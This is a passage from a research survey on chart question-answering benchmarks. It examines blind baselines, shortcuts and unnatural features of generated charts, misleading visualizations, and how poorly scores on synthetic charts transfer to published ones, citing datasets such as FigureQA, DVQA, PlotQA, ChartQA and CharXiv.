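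Predictable answers also affect what a model learns from a dataset. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare two models trained to minimise the usual loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. One uses the image as well as possible, and the other ignores it and guesses as well as possible. They show that the gap between their losses is exactly the information that the image adds once the question is known:

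I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Here H measures uncertainty about the answer A, V is the image and Q is the question. The last term is zero when the chart fully determines the answer. A balanced yes/no question then has a gap of 1 bit. If "no" is correct 90 per cent of the time, the gap falls to 0.47 bits, so training penalises a model less than half as much for not using the chart.

### PlotQA and LEAF-QA

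On PlotQA, Methani and colleagues measured 5.35 per cent accuracy for a question-only model and 4.84 per cent for an image-only one. Part of the improvement over FigureQA's 50 per cent is real, because few of PlotQA's questions can be answered by a coin flip. But the question-only model could only choose from a fixed list of answers, so its score is a poor estimate of B for a model that can write any number.

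A modern language model might guess more of the answers than older models could without seeing the chart. One of PlotQA's questions asks for the ratio of the price of diesel in Lebanon in 2010 to the price in 2014. When a quantity changes slowly, such ratios are close to 1. Relaxed accuracy accepts answers within 5 per cent of the true value, so a model that guessed "1" without seeing the chart could be marked correct.

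Results on PlotQA also show that a model with the image can do worse than a blind one. Two models designed for questions about photographs and the text in them scored 0.02 per cent or less, which is below zero after rescaling. Neither could produce the numbers that most of the questions ask for.

Chaudhry and colleagues report that a question-only model scored 18.85 per cent overall on LEAF-QA. It correctly answered about half of the questions whose answers are common words or counts, 21 per cent of those about the chart's type, and none whose answer was a label from the chart. On the extra test set of unfamiliar tables, its score on structure questions with common answers fell from 55.2 to 38.5 per cent. So some of what it had learned was specific to the tables it was trained on and would not help with charts of other data.

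### When the options give the answer away

In a multiple-choice question, a model without the chart is still given the options, so the relevant probability is P(a | q, options). With five well-chosen options, guessing gets 20 per cent of answers right on average, compared with perhaps 5 or 10 per cent for guessing a number outright. If the options are carelessly chosen, they can give away the answers, and a model can score as high as 100 per cent without the chart.

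An October 2026 study of 3D reasoning built such a case on purpose. Its generator made objects out of 10 to 15 blocks, and models had to count the blocks in each object from two views. The researchers then offered five answer options, always with the correct number third. Accuracy rose by an average of 39 points across 12 open-weight models. Without the images, Gemma4-31B, one of the 12, chose the third option every time and scored 100 per cent.

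The same study found clustered counts among the answers to its open questions. Without images, three models answered "3" every time they were asked how many floors of an object were visible, and they were right 43 per cent of the time.

Shuffling the options stops position from being a cue, but the numbers may still contain one. Suppose a chart generator takes the true value, 50, and makes the wrong options by adding and subtracting 10 and 20 per cent. The options are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and the right answer is the middle value on every chart in the test. The designer has to randomise where the true value ranks among the options, so that it is sometimes the smallest and sometimes the largest.

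### How much can current models answer blind?

Current models do well on chart tests when they have the image. *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional charts, reports that the leading models score 88 to 90 per cent or more on ChartQA, which pairs published charts with questions written by people and by a program, and around 90 per cent on CharXiv, which uses 2,323 figures from research papers. Scores without the image are much harder to find, both for these two tests and for the chart questions in MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because models have changed far more since 2018 than the tests that withhold the image have.

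A high raw score limits how much the missing blind score can matter. If a model could score 30 per cent on ChartQA without seeing the charts, a raw score of 90 would still rescale to 86 with that blind score set to zero. Guessing could explain most of a 90 per cent score only if the blind score were very high, which is unlikely where many answers are numbers. It is more likely if the model already knows the published data behind the charts.

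Results from other fields vary too much to fill the gap. Ahmed and colleagues asked five commercial models questions from ten domains, ranging from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, without the images. At least one of the five was right on 46.1 per cent of the questions. Guessing can score high on this measure, since five independent coin flips would include a right answer to a yes/no question 97 per cent of the time. The gain in accuracy from adding the image is more informative, and it was 1.2 percentage points in one domain and 77.3 in another.

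Scores fell sharply when models answered questions about chemical reaction diagrams without seeing them. These diagrams are closer to charts than X-rays are. For *ReactBench*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 diagrams from chemistry papers and patents and had experts write and check 1,618 questions about them. They gave two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Instruct, an open-weight model, the questions without the diagrams. On questions about numbers and text, both models fell from over 85 per cent to under 7. On questions about overall structure, the larger model fell from 57.4 to 8.9 per cent. Scores held up somewhat only on questions about tracing a path from one compound to the next, at 33 and 37 per cent, because some of those questions have few plausible answers.

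Some of these scores are worse than random guessing. Xu and colleagues explain that the models settled on default answers that happened to be wrong. They conclude that the test has no language prior to exploit, but the low scores don't support that conclusion. If a model picks the same option on every four-option question and is right 9 per cent of the time, the correct answer is among the other three options 91 per cent of the time. At least one of those three must then be correct on 30 per cent of the questions or more, and a text-only model trained on similar questions could learn which. The collapse in scores shows only that these two models can't answer from general knowledge or habit.

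A model can learn to score well on a visual test without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The same could happen with a synthetic chart test, whose generator can produce as many training questions as needed.

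The way researchers withhold the image also changes the result. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Xu and colleagues ran their blind test on the versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering, and these models consistently detected that the diagram was missing and declined to answer. A refusal scores zero whether or not the answer is predictable without the image. To get a useful baseline, the tester has to make the model answer every question or train a text-only model.

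### What a low blind score leaves open

A low blind score, properly measured, rules out answering from the wording alone. It doesn't measure how the model uses the image, and two of the early datasets show that a model can make very little use of it.

In DVQA, many questions mention a label from the chart, such as "How many units of the item branch were sold in the store sister?" The question-only model got 23.2 per cent of these right, and the Stacked Attention Network, which also had the chart image, got 26.5 per cent. Kafle and colleagues doubt that even this small gain came from reading bars. They think the model used the image to identify the kind of scale and then guessed a number in the right range. For example, if the axis runs to 100, a model can guess "50" instead of "5" and so do better than the question-only model without finding the right bar.

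Chaudhry and colleagues built a system for LEAF-QA that first reads the text in a chart and replaces each label in the question with a code for its role and position, such as the second label along the bottom. The system also answers with a position, which it turns back into a label. They tested a version that got only the question, coded from a perfect transcript of the chart's text, with no view of the bars, lines or slices. On questions whose answer is a label from the chart, this version was right 41.5 per cent of the time, while a model given only the ordinary question scored zero. The full system, with the same transcript and a view of the whole chart, scored 60.8 per cent.

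A model that never saw the charts' marks got about two-thirds of the full system's score on these questions, though Chaudhry and colleagues take their blind tests as evidence that LEAF-QA's answers are not biased. They don't explain how the model did this, but one likely cause is that some questions have several right answers, such as all the years in which growth was higher than in 2004, and their scoring accepts any one of them. The pattern also held on charts of data not used in training, where the model without the marks got 39.5 per cent.

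## What makes a generated chart unnatural, and how does that distort the score?

A model can read every mark correctly and still get a score that means little if nobody would publish charts like the ones in the test.

Published charts have faults too. Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformed by Visualization*, searched the web and social media for phrases such as "misleading chart", examined 6,500 of the images they collected, and found 74 types of fault in 1,143 charts. Some faults distort the data and give the reader the wrong message, while others confuse the reader, who then learns nothing. Generated charts can have both kinds of fault, but they can also be easier to read than published charts. Collections of bad charts don't include this last fault because nobody complains that a chart is too easy to read.

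### Labels that do the reader's work

FigureQA names each line after its colour, so a question such as "Does Medium Seafoam intersect Light Gold?" includes the colours to look for, and the model doesn't need the legend. On most published charts with several lines, the reader has to look up each name's colour in the legend and then find that colour in the plot.

Kafle and colleagues list FigureQA's use of colour names as labels among its limitations. In DVQA, the same noun can label a bar of any colour, texture or position. Swapping two colours in a DVQA legend changes what the chart means, while the same swap in FigureQA would only make the labels false.

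Reading labels is a large part of the work that FigureQA leaves out. Kafle and colleagues ran their own model, SANDY, once with a perfect transcript of each chart's text and once with the output of Tesseract, an open-source text-recognition program. On data retrieval questions, SANDY scored 65.4 per cent with the perfect transcript and 37.8 per cent with Tesseract. The bars were the same both times, so the drop of almost 28 points came from misread or missing words.

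Kahou and colleagues left this work out on purpose because they wanted to test reasoning separately from text recognition, which existing tools already did well. They objected that FigureSeer, an earlier set of figures from research papers, mixed reasoning with other tasks, such as locating the axes and matching line styles to the legend. That is a fair reason to build such a test, but a high score on FigureQA is then evidence that a model can compare coloured marks, and little evidence that it can work out which mark a question refers to.

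The colour names occasionally make a question harder instead. The generator picks from 100 colours and sometimes puts Dark Blue and Royal Blue lines in the same chart, which a human designer would avoid. This problem is small, at least for people. The editorial staff who took the test could answer "unknown" as a last resort, and did so for only 0.34 per cent of the questions, usually because two colours looked alike, one mark covered another, or the legend hid the relevant part of a line.

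### Labels that mean nothing

Answering DVQA's question about the accuracy of "algorithm vice on the dataset fear" takes ordinary chart reading, despite the odd wording. The model has to find the colour and pattern for "fear" in the legend, find the group of bars for "vice", pick out the matching bar in that group, and judge its height against the axis.

Arbitrary labels remove the context that helps a reader catch mistakes. Someone who reads a literacy rate of 4 per cent off a chart of rich countries will suspect an error and look again. But no accuracy figure would look wrong for an algorithm named "vice", so a model that is good at noticing implausible readings gets no credit for it.

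The numbers can also be inconsistent with the wording. Some DVQA charts are supposed to show what percentage of people prefer each object, but the generator picks each bar's percentage separately, so five bars add up to 275 per cent on average. Kafle and colleagues make the values total 100 only in some of the charts with grouped bars. Readers will usually get the wrong answer if they work out a hard-to-read bar by assuming that the shares add up to 100, which is a sensible assumption for most published charts of this kind.

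DVQA's labels are also unusually short, at one word each. Methani and colleagues built a system that turns a chart into a table and answers questions from it. The system scored 58.0 per cent on DVQA and 22.5 per cent on PlotQA, whose labels come from real statistics. Part of the gap is due to the harder arithmetic in PlotQA's questions. But Methani and colleagues also believe their system extracts tables more accurately from DVQA because of that dataset's short labels and limited variety.

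A model can learn a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns and use it as a shortcut. Kafle and colleagues tested two of their models on both DVQA test sets, one with familiar nouns and one with new ones. SANDY, which replaces each label with a code for its position, did equally well on both. MOM finds the part of the image that contains the answer and spells out the word letter by letter. On questions whose answer is a label, its score fell from 12.8 per cent with familiar nouns to 2.9 per cent with new ones. The labels were equally meaningless in both sets, so MOM's score with familiar nouns probably came partly from having learned the list.

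### Bars from 1 to 10 billion

On the logarithmic axis of DVQA's exponential charts, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. If the axis starts at b, the height of a bar with value v is proportional to

log10(v) − log10(b).

On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, bars with values of 10^2 and 10^8 are 2 and 8 units high. The taller bar is four times as high as the shorter one, but its value is a million times as large.

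Even the factor of four depends on where the axis starts. If it starts at 10, the bars are 1 and 7 units high, and the taller is seven times the height of the shorter. If it starts at 0.01, they are 4 and 10 units high, and the ratio is only 2.5. Bars normally show a value by their length from zero, but a logarithmic axis has no zero, so the reader has to ignore a bar's length and look at where its top falls on the axis.

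The logarithmic axis is the right choice for these numbers, because small bars would vanish on a linear one. DVQA's images are 448 pixels high, so even if a bar of 10^8 filled the whole height, a bar of 10^2 would be 0.0004 pixels high. The numbers themselves are unnatural, because the generator picks them at random and neighbouring bars can differ by a factor of a million.

How much this matters depends on the question. A logarithmic axis keeps the bars in the same order, so a model can identify the highest bar without recognizing the type of axis. For questions about a bar's value, misreading the axis causes a large error. On an axis from 1 to 10^10, a bar that reaches halfway up has a value of 100,000, but a model that treated the axis as linear would answer 5 billion.

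Sums can become easier. The two bars above add up to 100,000,100, but relaxed accuracy would accept 100,000,000, so a model could ignore the smaller bar and still be marked correct. DVQA avoids this problem by requiring the exact answer.

Whether a logarithmic axis misleads also depends on the reader. Lo and colleagues describe how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people complained that logarithmic charts flattened the curve of cases, while people who had learned to read such charts found linear ones misleading. Kafle and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic axes are uncommon in published bar charts, but they included some because they thought the case important to study. These charts make up a small share of the dataset, so they can have only a small effect on the overall score.

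### Years that the program treats as names

Some axes mislead because the program ignores what their labels mean. The labels on an axis can belong to three types of scale:

- On a *nominal* scale, the labels are names with no natural order, such as countries or DVQA's algorithms. The designer can put them in any order and space them evenly.
- On an *ordinal* scale, the labels have an order but no fixed distances, as with "small", "medium" and "large".
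- On a *numeric* scale, the distances have a meaning too. The gap between 2000 and 2010 is ten times the gap between 2010 and 2011.

A generated chart can become unnatural when the program treats a numeric scale as a nominal one. Matplotlib, which many chart generators use, spaces years by their true distances if they are stored as numbers, but treats them as evenly spaced categories if they are stored as text. The code runs without an error either way.

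In a constructed example, a table has values for just three years:

| Year | Value | Rise since the previous point | Years since the previous point | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2011 | 35 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The yearly rise goes from 1 to 5, so on a true time axis the second part of a line joining the points would be five times as steep as the first. If the program spaces the three years evenly instead, the second part is half as steep as the first, and growth seems to slow down.

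DVQA's labels are nouns, so it can't have this problem. PlotQA could, because not every quantity has a value for every year, and each chart shows 2 to 12 separate items along the horizontal axis. Methani and colleagues don't report any chart with unevenly spaced years, so this remains a risk rather than a documented fault. Their own question-answering system wouldn't detect such a chart, because it reads each year as text, uses it as a row heading, and ignores the distance between years.

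Even if PlotQA contains charts with uneven gaps, they would probably have a limited effect on its scores. Most of its known templates ask about values or their order, such as the price of diesel in a given year or whether the price rose every year. Uneven gaps don't change those answers, but they matter for questions about rates or the shape of a trend.

People do publish charts with this fault. Lo and colleagues found 52 charts with inconsistent tick intervals, 31 of them line charts. In one, the designer combined closely spaced historical data with a few distant projections and added visual cues to warn the reader, but Lo and colleagues still judged it misleading. They collected charts that people had complained about, so we can't tell from their collection how common the fault is among all published charts.

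Treating dates as names can also put them in the wrong order. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song et al., 2025) describes a COVID-19 chart that Georgia's public health department published in 2020. Its bars were sorted by case count instead of date, so infections seemed to be falling. A generator that sorts every bar chart by height would put dates out of order in the same way.

### Answers finer than the eye can see

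People find some FigureQA questions hard besides the ones about smoothness. The table compares the accuracy of Kahou and colleagues' editorial staff with the Relation Network's accuracy on the same questions.

| Question | People | Relation Network |
|---|---|---|
| Is X the maximum? | 97.2 | 83.5 |
| Is X greater than Y? (bars and pies) | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| Does X intersect Y? | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| Is X the low median? | 86.4 | 66.7 |
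| Is X the roughest? | 79.5 | 56.3 |
| Is X the smoothest? | 78.0 | 58.6 |

The staff did well on questions that charts are good for, such as which bar is tallest. They did worse on medians, especially when a chart had many bars in no particular order. Few readers of a bar chart would want to know which bar is the low median. Accuracy also varied by chart type. The staff got about 96 per cent right on bar charts, 88.3 per cent on pies, where slices of nearly equal size caused most of the mistakes, and 87.2 per cent on dot-line charts, where some marks hide others.

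The staff had trouble judging smoothness partly because some differences were too small to see. In other charts, they could see how two lines differed but didn't know which to call smoother, because one had many small bends and the other had a few large ones.

In such cases, people can't reliably tell by eye which line the roughness formula will rank as rougher. Take two lines of seven points, spaced one unit apart horizontally. One zigzags through heights 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Its slope changes by 2 at each of five bends, so its roughness is 10. The other is flat except for one spike of height h in the middle. Its slope changes by h, then 2h, then h, so its roughness is 4h, which is more than 10 when h is above 2.5. A person who always thinks the zigzag looks rougher is using the word sensibly but will be marked wrong for those taller spikes.

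The staff got 22 per cent of the "smoothest" questions wrong. People guess when they can't settle a question by eye, and half of those guesses are wrong, so at most about 44 per cent of these questions were undecidable for the staff. The true share is lower if they also made ordinary mistakes.

A program that measures pixels could do better than people here. But Kahou and colleagues wanted FigureQA to encourage "intuitive" understanding of figures, such as judging a chart by eye without rebuilding its data. A question that only exact measurement can answer works against that aim.

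For PlotQA, Methani and colleagues had annotators answer 5,860 questions about 160 charts, and they got 80.5 per cent right. Most of their errors came from imprecise numbers, even though the scoring allowed a 5 per cent margin. They were right 87.6 per cent of the time when the answer was a single number to read off the chart, but only 58.0 per cent of the time when they had to calculate a new number from several values.

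Part of this drop probably comes from small reading errors that grow in a calculation. Suppose two bars have values of 100 and 90, and a careful reader sees 102 and 88. Both readings are well within the 5 per cent margin, but the difference between them is 14 instead of 10, which is 40 per cent too high. The reader has understood the chart and the question but gets no credit. A margin based on the size of the final answer is strict for small differences between large values and generous for sums.

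### Charts that mislead on purpose

Other researchers deliberately use misleading charts to test whether they cause models to answer incorrectly. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) uses 143 questions about misleading charts, covering 17 types of misleader, and 124 about ordinary charts. Forty-two of the misleading charts had been in circulation, and the others came from CALVI and CHARTOM, two tests originally designed for people.

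One CALVI question is whether a country's income per person grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. It rose by 15,000 dollars in the earlier period and 7,000 in the later one, so the answer is yes. But the values on the vertical axis aren't evenly spaced, which distorts the line, so a reader has to check them to answer correctly.

Nineteen models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 26.4 per cent on the misleading charts, barely above the 25.6 per cent expected from guessing, and about 50 per cent on the ordinary charts. GPT-5, released in 2025, did much better on both, but still scored far lower on the misleading charts (55.9 per cent) than on the ordinary ones (89.5 per cent). More recent models may have narrowed the gap.

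These charts mislead people too. On CALVI, people's average accuracy drops from 80 per cent on ordinary charts to 39 per cent on misleading ones, and on CHARTOM it drops from 89 to 49 per cent. But the same features don't always mislead both people and models. When a chart showed values by area, people were right 91.5 per cent of the time and the 19 models 7.4 per cent. When a chart had two vertical axes with different scales, people scored 16.1 per cent and the models 35.5. The area comparison rests on only five questions and the double-axis comparison on eight.

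Chen and colleagues built a larger test, Misleading ChartQA, with 3,026 questions covering 21 types of misleader and 10 types of chart. Each question has four options. One is correct, one is the answer that the misleading design suggests, and the other two are simply wrong. Random guessing would pick the misleading option 25 per cent of the time and one of the other two wrong options 50 per cent of the time. On average, the models tested chose the correct answer 37.6 per cent of the time, the misleading one 35.0 per cent and one of the other two 27.4 per cent. The best model got 50.0 per cent right.

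Unlike with generated charts that are misleading by accident, someone making these tests knew that the chart was misleading, wrote a question about the misleading part, and checked that the answer followed the data. When a model picks the misleading option, the researchers therefore have good reason to think that the design misled it.

With an accidental misleader, even the answer key may be wrong. Suppose a generator draws the constructed chart of 2000, 2010 and 2011 with even spacing, and a template asks whether growth is slowing down. If the program compares the rises between table rows, it gets 10 and then 5, so the answer key is "yes". The drawn line also gets less steep, so a model that looks only at the slope is marked right. A model that reads the years and works out the yearly rates, 1 and then 5, is marked wrong.

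If the program divides by the number of years, the correct answer in the key is "no" and the results are reversed. FigureQA's roughness formula includes this safeguard by dividing each rise by the horizontal distance between the points. In either case, the overall score doesn't show that the question was unusual, and nobody has marked which wrong answer the chart suggests.

Checking misleading charts carefully takes a lot of work. For Misleading ChartQA, experts put together 155 questions, and GPT-4o then produced variations with new data, new styles and adjusted wording. An automatic check removed or corrected the obvious failures. Twenty doctoral students in data visualization then reviewed the remaining 4,263 questions, rejecting 29 per cent, revising 61 per cent and approving about 10 per cent without changes. The pipeline's instructions specified which misleader each chart was meant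 to contain, but there is no such instruction to check against when a generator produces misleaders by accident.

Tonglet and colleagues had three mid-sized models copy each chart into a table, and then gave only the table and the question to a text-only language model. Accuracy on the misleading charts rose by 15 to 20 points, because copying the values into a table removes misleaders such as an inverted or cut-off axis. A system that works this way would also be safe from many accidental misleaders in a generated test, as long as it copied the values correctly, but a system that judges the marks by eye, as people often do, would still be vulnerable to them.

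### What a strange axis can reveal

A chart with an odd axis can also show whether a model reads the axis at all, which an ordinary chart can't.

DVQA's mixture of scales does this to some extent. A bar that reaches halfway up can mean 5 on a linear chart, 50 on a percentage chart and 100,000 on a logarithmic one, and a model that ignored the axis couldn't tell which. Kafle and colleagues examined some of their models' wrong answers and found that the numbers were often on the right scale and roughly the right size, with small values for short bars and large values for tall ones. The models were getting some information from the axis. But with only three scales, a single number on the axis may be enough to identify the scale, so this is weak evidence that a model can use an axis unlike those it was trained on.

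Misleading ChartQA gives clearer evidence. When an axis ran in an unconventional direction, the models Chen and colleagues tested chose the misleading answer 63.0 per cent of the time, the correct answer 25.4 per cent and another wrong answer only 11.6 per cent. Guessing would have produced those other wrong answers about half the time, so the models weren't guessing. They had apparently read the marks and assumed that the axis ran the usual way.

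The models failed differently on stacked area charts, where each layer starts from the top of the one below. They picked the misleading answer only 13.8 per cent of the time but another wrong one 58.0 per cent of the time, which suggests they had trouble reading the chart at all. Accuracy was similar in the two cases, at about 25 and 28 per cent, so the two failures would look alike without the separate wrong options.

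People make many of the same mistakes on strange charts, so a model that fails on one isn't necessarily worse at reading charts than people are. A chart can also break a convention for good reason. Lo and colleagues point out that readers expect the smallest number at the top of a chart of rankings, so an inverted axis is the natural choice there, even though it would mislead elsewhere. A test that treated every inverted axis as misleading would be unfair to models that had learned this.

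Reading odd charts may also take a different skill from reading ordinary ones. Tonglet and colleagues found that the two models with the best scores on CALVI's misleading charts were among the three worst on ChartQA. They take this as a sign that progress on ordinary charts won't be enough to fix the problem. But CALVI has only 45 misleading questions, so a model's score has a standard error of about seven points. With most models scoring near chance, the top rankings could easily be due to luck.

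To show that the strange design itself causes the errors, CHARTOM pairs each misleading chart with an ordinary one of the same data, as Mahbub and colleagues did. All 19 models did worse on the misleading versions. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 64.3 to 23.2 per cent. DVQA has no such pairs, and Kafle and colleagues report scores by question type rather than by scale, so their results don't show how much harder the logarithmic charts were.

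## Do high scores on generated charts carry over to other charts?

A model can learn to read charts made by one program without learning to read charts in general. To check for this, researchers test models on data that differs from the training data. Some keep the same program and change only the colours or the words, while others use charts and questions made by people.

### New colours and new words

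On FigureQA, the Relation Network scored 76.5 per cent on charts with familiar colours and 72.4 per cent on charts with swapped colours, but the size of this drop depends on which version of the network Kahou and colleagues tested. These scores came from the version that did best during training on a separate set of charts with swapped colours. When they instead chose the version that did best on charts with familiar colours, it scored 67.7 per cent on familiar colours and 60.4 per cent on swapped ones, a drop of more than seven points. This version did worse even on familiar colours. Chance may have affected which version they kept, because they checked accuracy on one random batch of questions at a time.

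DVQA's second test set has new words instead of new colours. Kafle and colleagues tested their own models on both the original and the new words. In *ChartQA*, Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) tested three more models, which were also given the correct data table behind each chart. The scores are percentages of all questions answered correctly.

| Model | Familiar words | New words |
|---|---|---|
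| Stacked Attention Network | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| MOM | 40.9 | 37.3 |
| SANDY, with a perfect transcript | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| T5, with the data table | 94.3 | 81.4 |
| VL-T5, with the data table | 98.9 | 80.2 |
| VisionTaPas, with the data table | 99.4 | 99.4 |

New words lower some models' scores by up to 19 points and don't affect others. SANDY and VisionTaPas answer by pointing to a position in the chart or a cell in the table, so they can return an unfamiliar word as easily as a familiar one. MOM spells its answers letter by letter. T5 is a general-purpose language model that writes out its answers, and VL-T5 is a version that also takes image features. Both were given the new words in the table but still did much worse, which suggests that they had partly learned DVQA's vocabulary. The Stacked Attention Network almost never got even familiar labels right, so its score did not drop.

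These tests leave most of the generator unchanged, so even a perfect score on them is no evidence about charts from elsewhere.

### A model that beat people

By 2019, a model could outscore people on both datasets. Kafle and colleagues built PReFIL, a fairly simple network that combines the question with both simple image features, such as lines and patches of colour, and more complex shapes. On the FigureQA questions that Kahou's editorial staff had answered, PReFIL got 92.8 per cent right, against the staff's 91.2. It scored higher than the staff on 12 of the 15 templates, but lower on line charts, with 87.8 per cent against their 90.6.

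PReFIL also depended less on familiar colours than the Relation Network did. On the full test sets, swapping the colours lowered its score from 94.9 to 93.2 per cent. The score fell by only 0.4 points on vertical bar charts, but by 3.7 on line charts.

Nobody had yet measured how well people do on DVQA, so Kafle and colleagues had people answer 5,000 questions from the set with new words. They got 88.2 per cent right. PReFIL's score on that set depended heavily on who read the text for it:

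| Source of the chart's text | PReFIL's score |
|---|---|
| Perfect transcript | 96.5 |
| Improved text recognition | 80.0 |
| Tesseract | 69.5 |
| None | 47.9 |

PReFIL therefore beat people on DVQA only when it didn't have to read the labels. But it had learned to read the bars. Kafle and colleagues used it to rebuild each chart's data table by asking it DVQA's own template questions, such as those about the value of each bar in turn. It got 84 per cent of the values right, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing on a linear chart.

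They still didn't conclude that chart reading was solved. They pointed out that each dataset's charts can't vary beyond what one plotting library draws, and that the questions in both are formulaic. They also cited results on CLEVR, where models trained on templated questions did much worse on questions people wrote. They recommended that the next datasets use charts from real documents and questions from people.

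### What a model can learn about one generator

A model trained on DVQA can learn several of the dataset's rules besides learning to read charts. One rule is that the axis on a linear chart always ends at 10 unless the bars are stacked. Once a model has recognised that a chart is linear, it can convert a bar's height straight into a number and ignore the rest of the axis. On a published chart whose axis ends at 40, it would read a bar that reaches halfway up as 5 instead of 20.

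Generated and published charts also differ in where they place text. SANDY and PReFIL number the words in a chart. The word nearest the lower-left corner gets 0, the word closest to that one gets 1, and so on. Because DVQA places its labels in a few standard ways, a model can learn which numbers usually belong to which bars. Published charts often have a line at the bottom left naming the source of the data. That line would take the first numbers and shift all the others, so a model could match every bar to the wrong label. Kafle and colleagues expected such extra text to make the method fail.

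The list of possible answers is also specific to the dataset. PReFIL's version for DVQA has 107 outputs, of which 30 point to words in the chart and 77 stand for common answers such as "yes", "no" and "three groups". If a published chart shows a value of 13.2 without printing it, none of the 107 outputs is right.

A network trained from scratch on these images, as PReFIL was, has also never seen fonts, margins or line widths from any other program. If it relies on them, a blind baseline would not detect this, because the network still needs the image, and neither would a set of new words, because the same rules work on every chart that the generator draws. Such rules are shortcuts, like going by the position of the stars and moons, because they fail only on charts from other sources.

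### First tests on published charts

In 2018, Kafle and colleagues ran a small test using real bar charts from the internet and over 500 questions they wrote about the charts' structure, such as how many bars a chart has. Without further training, all their models based on the Stacked Attention Network scored about 59 per cent, 15 points above the question-only model. As they noted, this is positive transfer from synthetic to real charts.

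The loss is also large. The Stacked Attention Network scored 94.7 per cent on DVQA's own structure questions. When scores are rescaled so that the question-only model gets zero, the network gets about 90 on synthetic charts and about 27 on real ones. The structure questions were DVQA's easiest, with no labels to read or values to estimate.

Masry and colleagues changed both the charts and the questions in ChartQA. They collected about 21,000 charts from Statista, Pew Research, Our World in Data and the OECD. Paid workers wrote 9,608 questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from human-written summaries of Statista's charts. In a sample of 300 questions written by the workers, 76 per cent needed several operations. Many also identified marks by their appearance, such as "the rightmost light blue bar".

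PReFIL scored 96.5 per cent on DVQA but 4.8 per cent on ChartQA. Masry and colleagues explain that PReFIL can only output answers from a list, and many of ChartQA's answers aren't on any such list, so we can't tell much from the ChartQA score about whether it could read the charts.

Masry and colleagues designed VisionTaPas, a model that can calculate new numbers. Without the correct data tables, it scored 94.5 per cent on DVQA's new words, about 91 per cent on FigureQA and 45.5 per cent on ChartQA. They trained it on each dataset before testing it there, so the difference shows that ChartQA is harder, not that a skill failed to carry over. Much of the difficulty remains even when the model doesn't have to extract the data. When they gave VisionTaPas the correct data tables for ChartQA, its score rose only to 61.8 per cent, which means it still made about 70 per cent as many mistakes.

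The ChartQA paper tested transfer directly by training VisionTaPas and VL-T5 on PlotQA, which has real data but templated questions, and then testing them on the ChartQA dataset without further training. It also tried training them on PlotQA first and ChartQA afterwards.

| Model | Training data | Questions by people | Questions by a language model | All of ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | ChartQA | 29.6 | 61.4 | 45.5 |
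| VisionTaPas | PlotQA | 25.1 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| VisionTaPas | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 32.6 | 61.6 | 47.1 |
| VL-T5 | ChartQA | 26.2 | 56.9 | 41.6 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA | 22.1 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 40.1 | 63.6 | 51.8 |

When trained only on PlotQA, VisionTaPas lost 13.5 points and VL-T5 lost about half its score. Masry and colleagues attribute this to ChartQA's harder questions and more varied wording. The losses by question type fit the wording explanation better than the difficulty one. Both models lost only about four points on the harder, human-written questions, but 23 and 37 points on the easier ones written by a language model. This is probably because the language model's questions have their own style, which the models trained on ChartQA could learn from thousands of examples and the ones trained on PlotQA could not. But all the scores on the human-written questions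 were low, so they could not have fallen much.

The experiment is also a weaker test of reading charts than it might appear, because both models worked largely from a table that a separate program had extracted from each chart. Methani and colleagues had built an extraction program for PlotQA, but Masry and colleagues found that it didn't generalise well to real charts and replaced it with their own. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether the models could still understand the questions and do the arithmetic.

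### Synthetic charts as training data

The same experiment also gives good evidence for synthetic charts. Training VL-T5 on PlotQA before ChartQA raised its score from 41.6 to 51.8 per cent, with the largest gain on questions written by people, from 26.2 to 40.1. Patterns specific to PlotQA's chart generator would not have helped on charts from Statista or Pew, so the model learned something from the 74 templates that also applies to published charts and freely worded questions.

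VisionTaPas gained only 1.6 points. Masry and colleagues suggest that this is because it can't do nested arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and subtracting the result from a third, which ChartQA often requires. VL-T5 gained mainly on questions that need several operations but no nesting. Since both models received extracted tables, PlotQA probably helped VL-T5 more with calculation than with judging bar heights.

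Quantity may also explain part of the gain. ChartQA has about 28,000 training questions, while PlotQA has 28.9 million questions in all. But generators are meant to produce that many questions with little effort. In 2018, Kafle and colleagues expected synthetic charts to be useful as extra training data even for a model also trained on real ones.

A dataset that is good for training can still be a poor test, especially once models have trained on it, and by 2024 this had become a practical problem. If VL-T5's developers had reported its PlotQA score as evidence of chart reading, the score would also have reflected what the model had learned about PlotQA's own charts and templates.

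### The CharXiv stress test

Many developers of open-weight models added the training sets of older chart benchmarks to their training data, then reported scores on test questions from the same benchmarks. Some of these models outscored the best proprietary models on the chart questions in MathVista.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) suspected that the training and test questions were too alike. They picked seven open models or model families known to have trained on both DVQA and ChartQA: Mini-Gemini, InternLM-XComposer2, its 4KHD version, InternVL Chat V1.5, SPHINX V2, LLaVA 1.6 and IDEFICS 2. They took all 174 questions in one part of MathVista that came from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA, and made two new versions of this set:

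- In the *modified-question* set, they kept each chart and wrote a new question that didn't follow the old templates.
- In the *modified-chart* set, they kept the type of question but asked it about a different chart, taken from a research paper and of similar visual complexity.

They describe the changes as slight, but the modified charts are entirely different charts, not edited copies. They wrote all the new answers by hand and kept equal numbers of "yes" and "no".

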